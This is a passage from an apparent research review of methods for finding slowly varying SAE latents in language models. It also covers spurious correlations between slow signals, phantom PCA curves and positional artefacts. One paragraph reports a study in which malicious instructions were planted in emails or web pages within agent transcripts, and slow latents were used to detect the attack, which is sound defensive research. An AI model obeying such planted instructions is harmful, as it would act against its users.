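The slowest 0.5% of the Persistent SAE's latents (82 units) reach 0.79, close to the full dictionary's 0.83, while a random 0.5% reaches 0.54. Choosing latents by λ needs no subject labels, so this is a strong result for summarizing the current subject compactly. Adding a memory to an already trained SAE did not concentrate the information in the same way.

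The second row weakens the case for anything more specific. A probe on plain averages of an ordinary SAE's latents scores 0.91 when all the latents are available, the best result in the table. These averages reconstruct the activation poorly, explaining at most 33% of its variance, against 73% for the Persistent SAE. But subject information is evidently spread over many ordinary latents, and averaging them is enough for a probe to recover it.

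Much of the smoothness in Luo and colleagues' results comes from averaging. On the smoothness measure above, the states of the slowest 1% of latents score 0.047 in Pythia and 0.034 in Gemma. Before averaging, the same latents score 0.206 and 0.263, which is rougher than the ordinary SAEs. In one spliced text, with a sentence from each of four subjects, the cosine similarity between the states of slow latents was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects. Before averaging, the gap was 0.03. Some of that increase is automatic, because states at nearby tokens average over much of the same history.

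Relative to how common each kind of token is, the slow latents also favour punctuation and conjunctions, while fast latents favour nouns. Luo and colleagues cite other work that finds contextual information stored at tokens such as punctuation and conjunctions. The preference for punctuation is another source of co-activation. If two unrelated latents fired only at punctuation, and punctuation made up 10% of tokens, they would co-activate at ten times the chance rate, as the two French latents did. Real slow latents only lean towards punctuation, so the effect would be smaller, but subtracting each document's average would not remove it.

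Slow latents are also harder to explain. Luo and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, then use the description to predict where the latent fires. Fast latents scored 0.93 in Pythia and 0.89 in Gemma, while slow ones scored 0.84 and 0.79. The test uses the values before averaging, so it may underrate latents whose meaning emerges only over a passage. Still, a researcher will learn less from reading the top examples of a group of slow latents than from those of a group of fast ones.

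### Splitting activations into predictable and novel parts

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, object that ordinary SAEs treat each token as independent of the others. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, writes each activation as a sum:

x_t = D z_p,t + D z_n,t

Here D is a shared dictionary. An attention layer computes the predictable code z_p,t by combining earlier activations, with the current one as the query. An SAE then encodes the remainder as the novel code z_n,t. Only the novel code has to be sparse. The method assumes that the novel code is independent across tokens, but Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold.

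Before building their method, Lubana and colleagues measured how activations depend on their context. Projecting an activation onto the span of the 500 preceding ones captured up to 80% of its variance. Part of that is expected by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, where activations have 2,304 coordinates, a 500-dimensional subspace would capture on average 22% of the squared length of a vector in a random direction. They plot a baseline for this reason, and the dependence on context is still large.

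They also found that activations are non-stationary, meaning their statistics change along the text. The correlation between activations a fixed distance apart depended on their position, and the activations occupied more dimensions at later positions. Artificial sequences built to be stationary showed neither trend. The measures of co-variation introduced above (slowness, co-activation and energy correlation) all average over token positions, so a single score can mix different behaviour at the start of a text and later on.

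The learned predictable code mostly captures slow content. Lubana and colleagues split activations into slow and fast frequencies and compared each part with the codes, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 against the slow part and 0.18 against the fast part, and the novel code scored almost the reverse. Ordinary SAEs fell in between, scoring 0.35–0.37 against the slow part and 0.54 against the fast part.

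On web text, however, the predictable part supplied about 80% of the reconstruction's length but alone explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. One likely reason is that the predictable part contains a large offset that many tokens share, which would add length without distinguishing one token from another.

The predictable part also contains structure that changes within a document. Lubana and colleagues generated 50 short stories with clear event boundaries and subtracted the mean code to remove whatever was common throughout. The predictable codes were still much more similar within an event than across events, while ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity within or across events. In chat transcripts, the predictable code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. It also ordered tokens smoothly from early to late, so it reflected position as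 well as role.

The split worked best about halfway through the network. At layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 81% of the way through, the predictable part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest that later layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next token.

### Is document-level content the signal or the confound?

These methods are designed to find document-level content, and Bhalla and colleagues criticise ordinary SAEs for finding latents such as one for "The" at the start of sentences. Someone looking for the weekday circle wants nearly the opposite. A temporal SAE would probably leave the names of days to the low-level latents, a Persistent SAE to the fast ones, and Temporal Feature Analysis to the novel code. The slow part would hold subject, genre and language.

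A single experiment by Bhalla and colleagues supports both views. They compared the responses that people chose and rejected in a dataset of human preferences about harmful requests. Some latents were more active in rejected responses for obvious reasons, such as one for crime and malicious activities. Latents for legal and formal language, quotations and transition words were also more active in rejected responses. The rejected responses were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38, and the activity of these latents tracked the difference in length much more closely. Bhalla and colleagues rightly count this as a discovery about the dataset. Yet grouping latents by how they vary across responses might put formal language, quotations and transition words together because of response length.

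There is good evidence that slow content is a genuine signal. The persistence that Luo and colleagues measured depends on real document context, and slow content also affects what models do. When Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with 30 latents from each SAE, the latents from temporal SAEs changed the topic of the output while keeping it coherent over a wider range of steering strengths than the others did. Luo and colleagues had the same model read transcripts of AI agents, some with malicious instructions planted in emails or web pages. A probe trained at the end of the planted text still found a signal in the slow latents hundreds of tokens later, when the fast latents were near chance. Steering along the slow direction also had the largest effect on whether the model reported an attack.

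This last signal begins partway through a transcript, and the story events change several times within a text. Slowness-based methods therefore find whatever lasts across tokens, not only document identity, though much of what lasts comes from the document.

The evidence for shared subspaces is much weaker. Neither Bhalla and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues checked whether their slow latents jointly represent a multidimensional feature. Probes for subject labels cannot show whether they do, because a probe that predicts the subject from 82 latents would work equally well if each latent had its own unrelated direction.

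The closest thing to a test comes from Lubana and colleagues, who used texts generated by a random walk over a small graph whose nodes are ordinary words, such as "apple" and "car". After enough steps, the model's activations arrange the words in the shape of the graph, which the model could not have learned in training. A two-dimensional projection of the predictable code recovered that shape clearly, while ordinary SAEs and the novel code recovered it only in part. Replacing the last word's code with that of another node changed the model's predictions as the graph implies for 4 of the 9 nodes tested.

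Here a method built on persistence recovered a multidimensional structure. But Lubana and colleagues knew its shape in advance, and every text was the same kind of walk, so topic, language and formatting hardly varied. These vary a great deal in a natural corpus, and a projection onto the two strongest directions would probably show them instead of a structure like this one.

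## Can unrelated signals look related only because both change slowly?

The two French latents co-activated because both depended on the language of the document. Two signals can also correlate strongly when nothing connects them, if both change slowly and the sample is short. This affects any search for latents that vary together. It can also make the activations from a single text form a curve that looks like a multidimensional feature.

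### Nonsense correlations

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the death rate with the Church of England's share of all marriages for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell over the period, and their correlation was 0.95. By the ordinary significance test, the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule called the correlation "simply sheer nonsense" and rejected the idea that the progress of science explained both declines.

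The ordinary test assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. Both of Yule's series drifted downwards for decades, so 46 years of data contained far fewer than 46 independent observations. To show how misleading this can be, he took two sine waves a quarter of a period apart, the same pair that traces a circle. Their correlation over a full period is zero, but over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, and two straight lines have a correlation of +1 or −1. Even when the sample covered nine-tenths of a period, the most common correlations were those furthest from the true value of zero.

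Yule then ran experiments with samples of ten observations. Correlations between series of independent random numbers had a standard deviation of 0.32. For random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, the standard deviation was 0.51. He also made smoother series, in which successive steps were positively correlated. About 58% of the correlations between these were above 0.8 or below −0.8.

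Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. The usual test at the 5% level gave a false positive in 76% of the pairs. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the false positive rate was 96%. Training a linear probe on many slow latents within a single text carries much the same risk. When Granger and Newbold used the step-to-step changes of the random walks instead, the rate for one predictor fell to 8%. But taking differences removes most of the slow variation, which makes it a poor fix for anyone looking for slow features.

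### How many independent observations a text is worth

The size of the error has a simple formula for one common model of a slow signal, the first-order autoregressive model, in which each value is a fixed multiple a of the previous one plus fresh noise. Values k tokens apart then have correlation a^k. Let x and y be two independent signals of this kind, with neighbour correlations a and b.

The estimated correlation between them is essentially the average of the products x(t)y(t). Two of these products that are k tokens apart have a correlation of a^k × b^k, or (ab)^k. Adding up these correlations shows that the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

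1 + 2(ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …) = (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

Dividing the number of tokens n by this factor gives the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

Granger and Newbold quote the same variance from a 1954 book by M. G. Kendall. If a and b are both 0.99, then ab = 0.9801 and 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. The chance spread of a correlation, roughly 1/√n_eff, is then about 0.1, compared with 0.01 if the tokens were independent.

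Both signals have to change slowly for this to happen. If b = 0, then n_eff = n, no matter how slowly x changes. A latent that fires at isolated, unpredictable tokens therefore does not cause this problem.

When a and b are equal and close to 1, n_eff is approximately nΔ/2, where Δ is the slowness score. A method that selects the slowest signals also selects the pairs most prone to chance correlation. For two signals of equal slowness measured over 10,000 tokens, the formula gives:

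| Kind of signal | Slowness score Δ | Neighbour correlation | Effective sample size | Chance spread of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 2 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Persistent concept | 0.1 | 0.95 | 512 | 0.04 |
| Slower concept | 0.02 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Document-level signal, 1,000-token documents | 0.002 | 0.999 | 10 | 0.32 |

The last row makes sense, because 10,000 tokens contain ten such documents and the signal takes only one value in each.

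Smoothing can create this problem. Smoothing two pure-noise latents with the running state of a Persistent SAE, using λ = 0.9, gives each a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens. For estimating the correlation between the two latents, 10,000 tokens are then equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones, which triples the spread expected by chance.

The formula probably understates the problem in real activations, because it assumes that persistence decays exponentially, which is much faster than the τ^(−0.32) decay that Luo and colleagues measured in natural text. Suppose two signals each have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring tokens, which then falls at the measured rate up to a distance of 512 tokens and is zero beyond that. Using only the 0.5, the formula estimates that 10,000 tokens are equivalent to 6,000 independent ones. Summing the actual correlations gives about 770.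 This is only a rough guide, since their measure of persistence is not quite the same as a correlation.

A longer sample doesn't reduce spurious correlation between independent random walks. Johansen (2007) writes in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series* that the correlations between some independent processes of this kind seem not to converge. Activations cannot wander without limit across a whole corpus, but a signal whose memory is longer than a text will look like a random walk within that text.

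### What this does to a search over millions of pairs

A temporal SAE has about 3,200 high-level latents, which form 5.1 million pairs. Suppose the latents are all unrelated, each has a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring tokens, and a researcher correlates every pair over 10,000 tokens.

Testing so many pairs will produce flukes, so a careful researcher divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs. If the tokens were independent, only correlations beyond ±0.057 would then pass, and there would be a 5% chance of even one false discovery. But the true spread is 0.1, ten times the assumed spread, so about 2.9 million pairs pass despite the correction.

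Raising the threshold to 0.3 leaves roughly 13,000 false pairs, or about eight for each latent. If the researcher then treated each connected set of latents as a group, as Engels and colleagues did with decoder directions, nearly all 3,200 latents would probably end up in one group. The largest correlation would be around 0.5, high enough to look convincing.

Chance correlations between slowly changing signals shrink with more text, which is the main difference from correlations caused by shared document content. With 100 million tokens, the spread of chance correlations falls to 0.001. The correlation of 0.47 between the two densely firing French latents would stay the same in a corpus of any size.

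But even a large corpus can contain little evidence about a rare latent. Suppose every document has 1,000 tokens, and two unrelated latents each fire in 10 of 1,000 documents, on 5% of the tokens in those documents. There is about a 90% chance that they share no document, in which case their co-activation ratio is zero. If they share one, they fire together on 2.5 tokens on average, compared with the 0.25 that independence predicts, so the ratio is about 10. About one unrelated pair in ten would therefore reach the ratio the French latents had. For such rare latents, the number of documents in which they fire matters much more than the number of tokens.

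### How neuroscience made the same error

Neural activity also drifts slowly, as do many of the variables neuroscientists compare it with. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer reported that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

Several prominent studies had reported that 10–40% of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent how much reward an animal expects from a particular action. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) challenged this claim by simulating 20,000 neurons whose firing rates followed random walks and pairing them at random with simulated learning sessions. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as representing the value of an action, when chance should have produced slightly less than 10%.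 It also identified 42% of the simulated neurons that really did represent these values, so the share of neurons that passed could not show whether the representation existed.

They then applied a more robust test to recordings in which earlier work had identified action-value neurons, and detected no representation of action values. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) defends the claim that neurons represent these values, but acknowledges in its introduction that neural activity and action values both fluctuate slowly, which makes a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate.

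In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons with slowly drifting firing rates over 200 trials, along with an unrelated behavioural variable. The standard approach, regressing behaviour on the neurons, gave a significant result in all 1,000 simulations. Several common remedies, including cross-validation, also failed, with false positive rates of up to 100%. Cross-validation fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, which helps little if the held-out trials come from the same recording and share its drift.

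Economists have been more optimistic about corrections. McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, argues that a conscientious researcher would notice the leftover autocorrelation and re-estimate with a correction for it. In his simulations of several typical cases, this correction brought error rates close to the correct ones. Harris's drifts mixed sudden shifts with long-memory noise, which a simple correction may not fit. The persistent activations that Luo and colleagues describe seem closer to Harris's case.

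To avoid this problem, Harris counts two time series as correlated only if their relationship holds across repeats of the experiment, not just across time points within one session. For language models, each new document can serve as a repeat, and researchers can collect far more documents than a laboratory can collect recordings. They can then test whether two latents vary together more closely within the same document than when one latent's activity comes from a different document.

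Passing such a test would not rule out a common cause. Harris warns that if recording quality and an animal's performance both declined over successive sessions, they would correlate across sessions without any direct link. The French latents would also pass, because they share a real common cause, the language of the text.

### Why smooth data produce phantom waves

Slow change also affects plots of activations. To see their shape, researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Plotting the first two components against each other gives a two-dimensional view.

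Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this view looks like for a random walk. They were studying plots of how a network's parameters move during training, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of vectors. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are nearly at right angles to one another. The squared distance between two points is then proportional to the number of steps between them, and the path has no preferred direction or shape.

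PCA nevertheless gives it one. Component k carries a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²)

which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

cos(πkt/n)

The first component is half a wave that runs from one extreme to the other, so it separates early points from late ones. The second is a full wave and separates the middle of the walk from its two ends. If c is the value of the first wave, the second is 2c² − 1, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves closely matched these predictions.

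They extended the result to autoregressive signals, which are pulled back towards an average instead of wandering freely. The components are still waves, but the variance is spread more evenly among them if the signal's memory is short compared with the length of the sequence.

Maxwell Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that the effect occurs for smooth signals in general, not only for random walks. In a commentary on it, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording note that PCA produces waves from data that are smooth in time or space, and that plots of the leading components often have shapes that seem easy to interpret. Park's *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) derives a related result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every position. In such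 data, a sine and a cosine of the same frequency carry equal variance, and plotting one against the other gives a closed circle.

Small shifts in time have a similar effect. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) considers neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own small delay τ. The response of each neuron is then approximately

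a·z(t) + a·τ·z′(t)

where a is the neuron's sensitivity and z′ is the rate of change of z. PCA finds one component that looks like the signal and another that looks like its rate of change, although there is only one signal. In that example the delays came from pooling neurons recorded in different sessions. A researcher reads all the coordinates of a language model's activation at the same token, so any delays between them would be real. The activations would then occupy a second dimension, but it would reflect timing and not a second property of the text.

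### How an arc across a text can pass for a feature

Suppose a researcher applies PCA to the activations for one 500-token text and colours each point by its position in the text. If the activations drift like a random walk, the points will form a smooth arc, with the tokens in order along it. One would expect the same curved one-dimensional path in a two-dimensional subspace if the model represented some gradually changing quantity in two dimensions.

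The arc can be easy to see even when the drift is not a large part of the activation. Suppose the drift supplies 30% of the variance, and the other 70% is noise that differs at every token and spreads evenly over the components. The drift then gives the first component about 18% of the total variance and the second about 5%, while the noise adds only about 0.1% to each.

Averaging over many texts doesn't remove the arc either. If each text has its own random drift, the average activation at each position is a smaller random walk, and its PCA curve has the same shape because that shape depends only on shares of variance. But drifts that are unrelated between texts point in unrelated directions, so two halves of a corpus would give arcs in different planes.

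An analysis won't necessarily show the arc or its exact proportions, because the derivation requires many more dimensions than steps. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so this condition roughly holds for a single text or for averages over a few hundred positions, but a corpus of millions of tokens is far from meeting it.

The weekday circles of Engels and colleagues are not an artefact of drift, because their points are arranged by the day named, not by position in the text, and interventions support them too. The circle for years in GPT-2 has no such support from interventions. Years are an ordered sequence, just as tokens are. If activations for neighbouring years are similar and the similarity fades gradually with distance, PCA will bend the sequence into a curve. The similarity would be real, but the curve would not show that the model uses two dimensions to represent the year.

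Methods designed to find rotations have the same weakness. Dyer and Kording cite an analysis showing that jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for oscillating dynamics, finds rotations in neural data even when there are none.

### Has anyone tested for this in language models?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether phantom curves from PCA or chance correlation between slow signals accounts for any of the shapes or groups of latents that researchers have found in language-model activations.

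Some existing controls come close to testing for this. Luo and colleagues ran a check with latents from unrelated text, which is similar to comparing one recording with another, but they did not apply it to correlations between pairs of latents. Lubana and colleagues used artificial stationary sequences for a different purpose. A test for nonsense correlation would need surrogate signals that change as slowly as the real ones but are unrelated to each other.

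The error from slow change is probably small when researchers compute pairwise statistics over millions of tokens from many thousands of documents, provided the latents fire in many of those documents. It is a serious possibility for rare latents and for any conclusion drawn from how activations change through a single text. If a signal's values at neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.99, a few hundred tokens give only as much information as a handful of independent observations.

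## How do token position and the causal mask create shared variation?

Anything in the activations that depends on a token's position repeats across texts, so a larger corpus makes the pattern clearer. This differs from chance correlations between slow signals, which vary from text to text and shrink as the corpus grows. The causal mask adds another regularity because it gives neighbouring activations almost the same input.

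### Encodings that add a vector to every token

Attention without a mask ignores word order. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that a transformer therefore needs some positional encoding to tell the 1st word from the 10th. The original transformer adds a fixed vector to each token's embedding, which is the vector that represents the token at the input. Coordinates 2k and 2k+1 of the vector for position t are

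sin(ω_k t) and cos(ω_k t), with ω_k = 10000^(−2k/d)

where d is the number of coordinates. The fastest pair repeats about every six tokens, and the slowest takes tens of thousands. GPT-2 and similar models instead learn one vector for each position during training. The learned vectors also change smoothly, so those for neighbouring positions are very similar.

Smooth change gives excellent slowness scores. Suppose that every text has 1,000 tokens and starts at position 1. A wave that completes one cycle per text then scores

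Δ = 2 − 2cos(2π/1,000) ≈ 0.00004

The wave's score is 50 times better than the 0.002 of a document-level signal, because the wave changes very little at each step and ends each text where it began, so it doesn't jump at the boundary. A signal that climbs steadily through each text scores about 0.012 because it drops back at the start of the next. If the researcher leaves out the steps between texts, the climbing signal scores 0.000012, slightly worse than the document-level signals, which score exactly 0.

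Slow feature analysis would return the plane spanned by this wave's sine and cosine. In that plane, the tokens of every text would trace a circle, with position as the angle. A method that groups signals whose energies are positively correlated would separate the two coordinates, because their energy correlation is −1 when the circle is active at every token.

### Why rotary encodings don't remove position

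Many recent models use *rotary* encodings, which add nothing to the activation. Each attention head computes a query vector for the token that is attending and a key vector for each token it could attend to, and the inner product of the two sets the attention score. A rotary encoding first rotates both vectors, by an angle proportional to the token's position. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n becomes

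(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · R(n − m)k

which depends on the two positions only through the distance between them. One might therefore expect activations in a rotary model to carry no information about absolute position.

In practice, attention patterns carry some information about absolute position, mostly near the start of the sequence. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, fitted the attention of each head in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B with one free value for every distance, then measured how much adding absolute position improved the fit. Absolute position explained a further 25–31% of the variance for the first five tokens, about 3% for the 13th to 25th, and roughly 1% after the 50th. In Llama, the results on random tokens matched those on natural text, so the effect doesn't depend on content.

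The softmax is part of the explanation. It divides each token's attention scores by their sum so that the weights add up to 1, and under the causal mask that sum covers 5 tokens for the 5th token and 500 for the 500th. The weights therefore depend on position even if the scores depend only on the distance between tokens. The sum changes fastest at the start of a text, and it soon levels out if the scores fall off quickly enough with distance.

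The rest comes from position information in the residual stream. To separate the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from the trained models and measured what remained. By this method, the mask accounted for 49% of the effect on the first five tokens in Mistral, 62% in Llama and 80% in Qwen. This split is uncertain because the models were trained with the mask, and removing it may change their activations in other ways. The results also vary by analysis. In Mistral, the residual stream's share is 12% in one analysis and averages 66% across layers in another.

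Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, traced how positional information builds up across layers. They continued training several versions of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, including one with rotary encodings and one with no positional encoding. They averaged the activations at each position over 32,000 texts, which cancels most of the effect of content and leaves the effect of position. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinctive averages, but by the seventh layer the averages differed at every position.

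The position averages of later tokens seem to depend more on the first few tokens than on those that follow. When Dong and colleagues removed what the first four tokens passed on through attention, the averages beyond token 256 had a cosine similarity to the originals of −0.16 in the version with no positional encoding and 0.84 in the rotary version. Removing the contributions of tokens 4 to 256 instead left the similarity at 0.98 or above in both. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern, with a similarity of 0.75 after removing the contributions of the earliest tokens and 0.9995 after removing those of tokens 32 to 256.

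### How large the position part is and what shape it has

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation h of token t in text c into four parts:

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

- μ is the average over all tokens in all texts.
- pos(t) is the average activation at position t over all texts, minus μ.
- ctx(c) is the average activation of text c over all its positions, minus μ.
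- resid(c,t) is what remains.

Signals for language and topic belong mainly to the context term, ctx(c). The name of a weekday at one token belongs mainly to the residual term, resid(c,t). Song and Zhong note that this residual is not negligible, but they did not study it closely.

They applied this to several models, using thousands of texts cut to 512 tokens. They left out the first token, because it draws so much attention that it distorts the plots. To measure the size of the position part, they took its greatest spread along any direction and divided by the greatest spread of the activations themselves. The results on web text, averaged over layers, were:

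| Model | Positional encoding | Relative size of the position part | Estimated number of dimensions | Cosine between pos(t) and ctx(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vector for each position | 0.84 | 11 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM (560M) | Penalty on attention to distant tokens | 0.30 | 10 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 0.14 | 9 | 0.19 |

In GPT-2, the relative size stays above 0.97 through the first eight of twelve layers. The square of this ratio is a lower bound on the share of variance that position alone explains along some direction in the activations, so that share is at least about 95% in these layers. PCA on these activations would probably find position first. By the final layer, the relative size is below 0.1. The three models also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't prove that position encoding causes the difference between them.

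In all three models the position part forms a smooth curve, often a spiral, in a few dimensions. As with phantom waves, the shape itself is weak evidence, because smoothness alone is enough to produce it. Song and Zhong prove that if the similarity between positions changes smoothly, a few slow waves can approximate the whole pattern of similarities. But random drift cannot explain the curve's size. Averaging over 6,400 texts shrinks drift that is unrelated between texts to about 0.01 of its original size, and the ratios in the table are at least ten times larger. The curve also remains in BLOOM when the texts are random tokens.

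The smoothness of the position part seems to depend on training with language. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer to add numbers and found that its position part was jagged. The slowest waves accounted for about half of the structure in its similarities, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2.

GPT-2 and Llama 2 differ in a way that the estimated number of dimensions does not show. Dividing the total variance of the position part by the variance along its main direction gives 2 for a circle and 1 for a line. This ratio was about 2 in most layers of GPT-2, but between 1.00 and 1.05 in Llama 2 on web text. Nearly all the position variance in Llama 2 therefore lies along one direction, and the spiral adds little. A few very large activations at early positions could produce this result, but Song and Zhong did not test that.

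Song and Zhong describe the position and context parts as nearly orthogonal, which would make groups of position signals easy to tell from groups of topic signals. This is true in GPT-2 but less so in Llama 2, a rotary model. On their measure of overlap, where chance is about 0.1, Llama 2 scored 0.19 on web text and 0.32 on Wikipedia text. In a rotary model, a direction that varies with position may therefore also vary with topic.

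### Latents that track position

SAEs learn latents for position. In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, an informal note from a few days' work, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied GPT-2 small before its first layer, where the activation is exactly the sum of a token vector and a position vector. They could therefore compute every combination. Of 24,576 latents, about 50 responded to position, and hardly any responded to both position and token. Most position latents covered a range of positions, while the first few positions had latents of their own. Before the threshold that sets most latents to zero, each position latent followed nearly a sine wave across the text and rose above zero only once.

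These latents would score highly in a search based on windowed co-activation. Suppose one latent fires at positions 41–50 and another at positions 51–60 in every text, and each text has 128 tokens, the length used to train this SAE. They never fire on the same token, so their same-token ratio is zero. But with a window of 10 tokens on either side, the ratio is about 4, and with texts of 1,000 tokens it would be about 33.

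The decoder directions of these latents lie along the curve of GPT-2's position vectors, so grouping them is geometrically sound. They share a subspace, just as the latents around the weekday circle do. Chughtai and Lau make the same comparison and note that describing each latent well still misses how the whole set is arranged. The likely mistake is misinterpreting the group. The strongest examples of a latent for the first ten positions might all be titles, bylines and opening phrases, so a researcher could easily label the group "beginnings of articles".

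Sun and colleagues found a wider variety of position latents in Gemma 2 2B, which uses rotary position embeddings. Some dense latents track the distance from the start of the text, and others track the distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence. The paragraph and sentence latents are prominent before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole text appear throughout the model. Adding extra line breaks did not affect the paragraph latents, which suggests that they track real paragraphs rather than formatting. Because paragraphs start at different places in different texts, subtracting the average activation at each text position would leave most of the variation in the paragraph latents.

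Position can also make latents co-activate when neither represents position. Suppose two unrelated latents fire only in the first 5% of each text, one on dates and the other on author names, and fire independently within that stretch. Their co-activation ratio is 1/0.05 = 20, by the same formula used for two latents that fire only in French. A researcher who concluded from this ratio that the latents share a subspace would be wrong.

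### What averaging unrelated tokens produces

The causal mask would create similar activations even if the text were meaningless. Suppose that each token starts as a vector e_i of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and that attention gives every available token equal weight. Token t then holds the average

a_t = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_t) / t

For an earlier token s, the averages a_s and a_t have s vectors in common. Their inner product is s × (1/s) × (1/t) = 1/t, and their lengths are 1/√s and 1/√t. The cosine similarity is therefore

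(1/t) / (1/√s × 1/√t) = √(s/t)

The running averages at tokens 99 and 100 have a correlation of 0.995, even though the tokens are unrelated to each other. If the researcher rescales a projection of these averages to constant variance, its slowness score near token 100 is about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the persistent concept, where a lower score means slower variation.

The residual stream also preserves each token's own vector. If token t holds e_t + a_t, the cosine between tokens 99 and 100 falls to about 0.02, because the average of 100 unrelated vectors has a length of only 0.1 and the token's own vector dominates the sum. Nearer tokens are still slightly more alike, but random variation would hide this trend in any single pair, since two random vectors in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

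Real models need not give the two parts equal weight. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, worked out the proportions for an untrained transformer with no positional encoding, the usual initial weights and random input vectors. Attention is then nearly uniform, and the variance of its output at position t is proportional to 1/t. With their settings, the output has about 236/t times the variance of the token's own vector, or 2.4 times at token 100. The next table compares token 100 with three earlier tokens under each assumption:

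| Earlier token | Average only | Average plus own vector at equal weight | Chi and colleagues' proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 99 | 0.995 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

So the mask alone could make neighbouring activations either almost identical or almost unrelated, depending on how large the attention output is.

### Do trained models show this effect?

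Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025, *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*) tested whether nearer tokens have more similar activations in small transformers, most with six layers and about 10 million parameters. They compared each token with pairs of tokens at or before it, and scored how often the nearer of the two had the more similar activation. The score is about 0.5 if similarities are random and 1 if similarity always rises with nearness.

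In untrained models, the score was 0.47–0.49 for the token embeddings and 0.97–1.00 after every layer of attention. In models trained on four tasks (adding numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding a digit in a string, and working out how a string had been reordered), the embeddings scored 0.48–0.58 and the layers after them 0.76–0.99. The score usually peaked around the second layer and then fell, perhaps because the later layers relied less on position.

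Two further comparisons support the averaging explanation. When Zuo and colleagues made the initial weights ten times larger, which makes attention less uniform, the scores after each layer fell to 0.55–0.73. Transformers without a causal mask showed no pattern, although these models were given learned position vectors, which they needed in order to train.

These experiments leave the size of the effect in a large language model uncertain. The inputs had only 9 to 22 tokens, and the tasks were synthetic. In the rotary models that Ruscio and colleagues studied, position had its largest effect on the first 25 tokens, so Zuo and colleagues may have tested the positions where it is strongest. Their score also measures the order of the similarities, not their size. The equal-weight calculation above would score a perfect 1, although no cosine with token 100 exceeds 0.02. The result therefore shows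 that the mask orders similarity by distance and that training on these tasks doesn't erase this order, but not that neighbouring tokens are similar enough to mislead a search for shared subspaces.

Chi and colleagues proposed a different signal for position. The average of t unrelated vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so the size of the attention output could indicate position. A probe could recover positions from their untrained model, and it did better with more layers. When they trained a model without positional encodings on web text, its lowest layer still showed the decline in variance with position, but higher layers deviated from it.

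Position affects both the length and the direction of the same average, which gives two signals. To compare the two signals, Zuo and colleagues applied their score to the length of the activations. In the final layer of the trained models, length scored about 0.6 on average and cosine similarity 0.82. Probes also predicted position better from cosine similarity than from variance in almost every layer. Neither signal was fully reliable, so they conclude that the two together probably don't explain how these models solve tasks that need exact positions.

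### Shrinking variance and energy correlation

The decline in variance matters for grouping even if the model never uses it. If the projections onto two directions are normally distributed and independent at each position, but both have variance proportional to 1/t at position t, their squares both tend to be larger early in the text and so vary together across tokens. Over 512 tokens, the correlation between the squares is 0.32, about the same as the 0.33 for the two directions of a weekday circle that is on at 1% of tokens.

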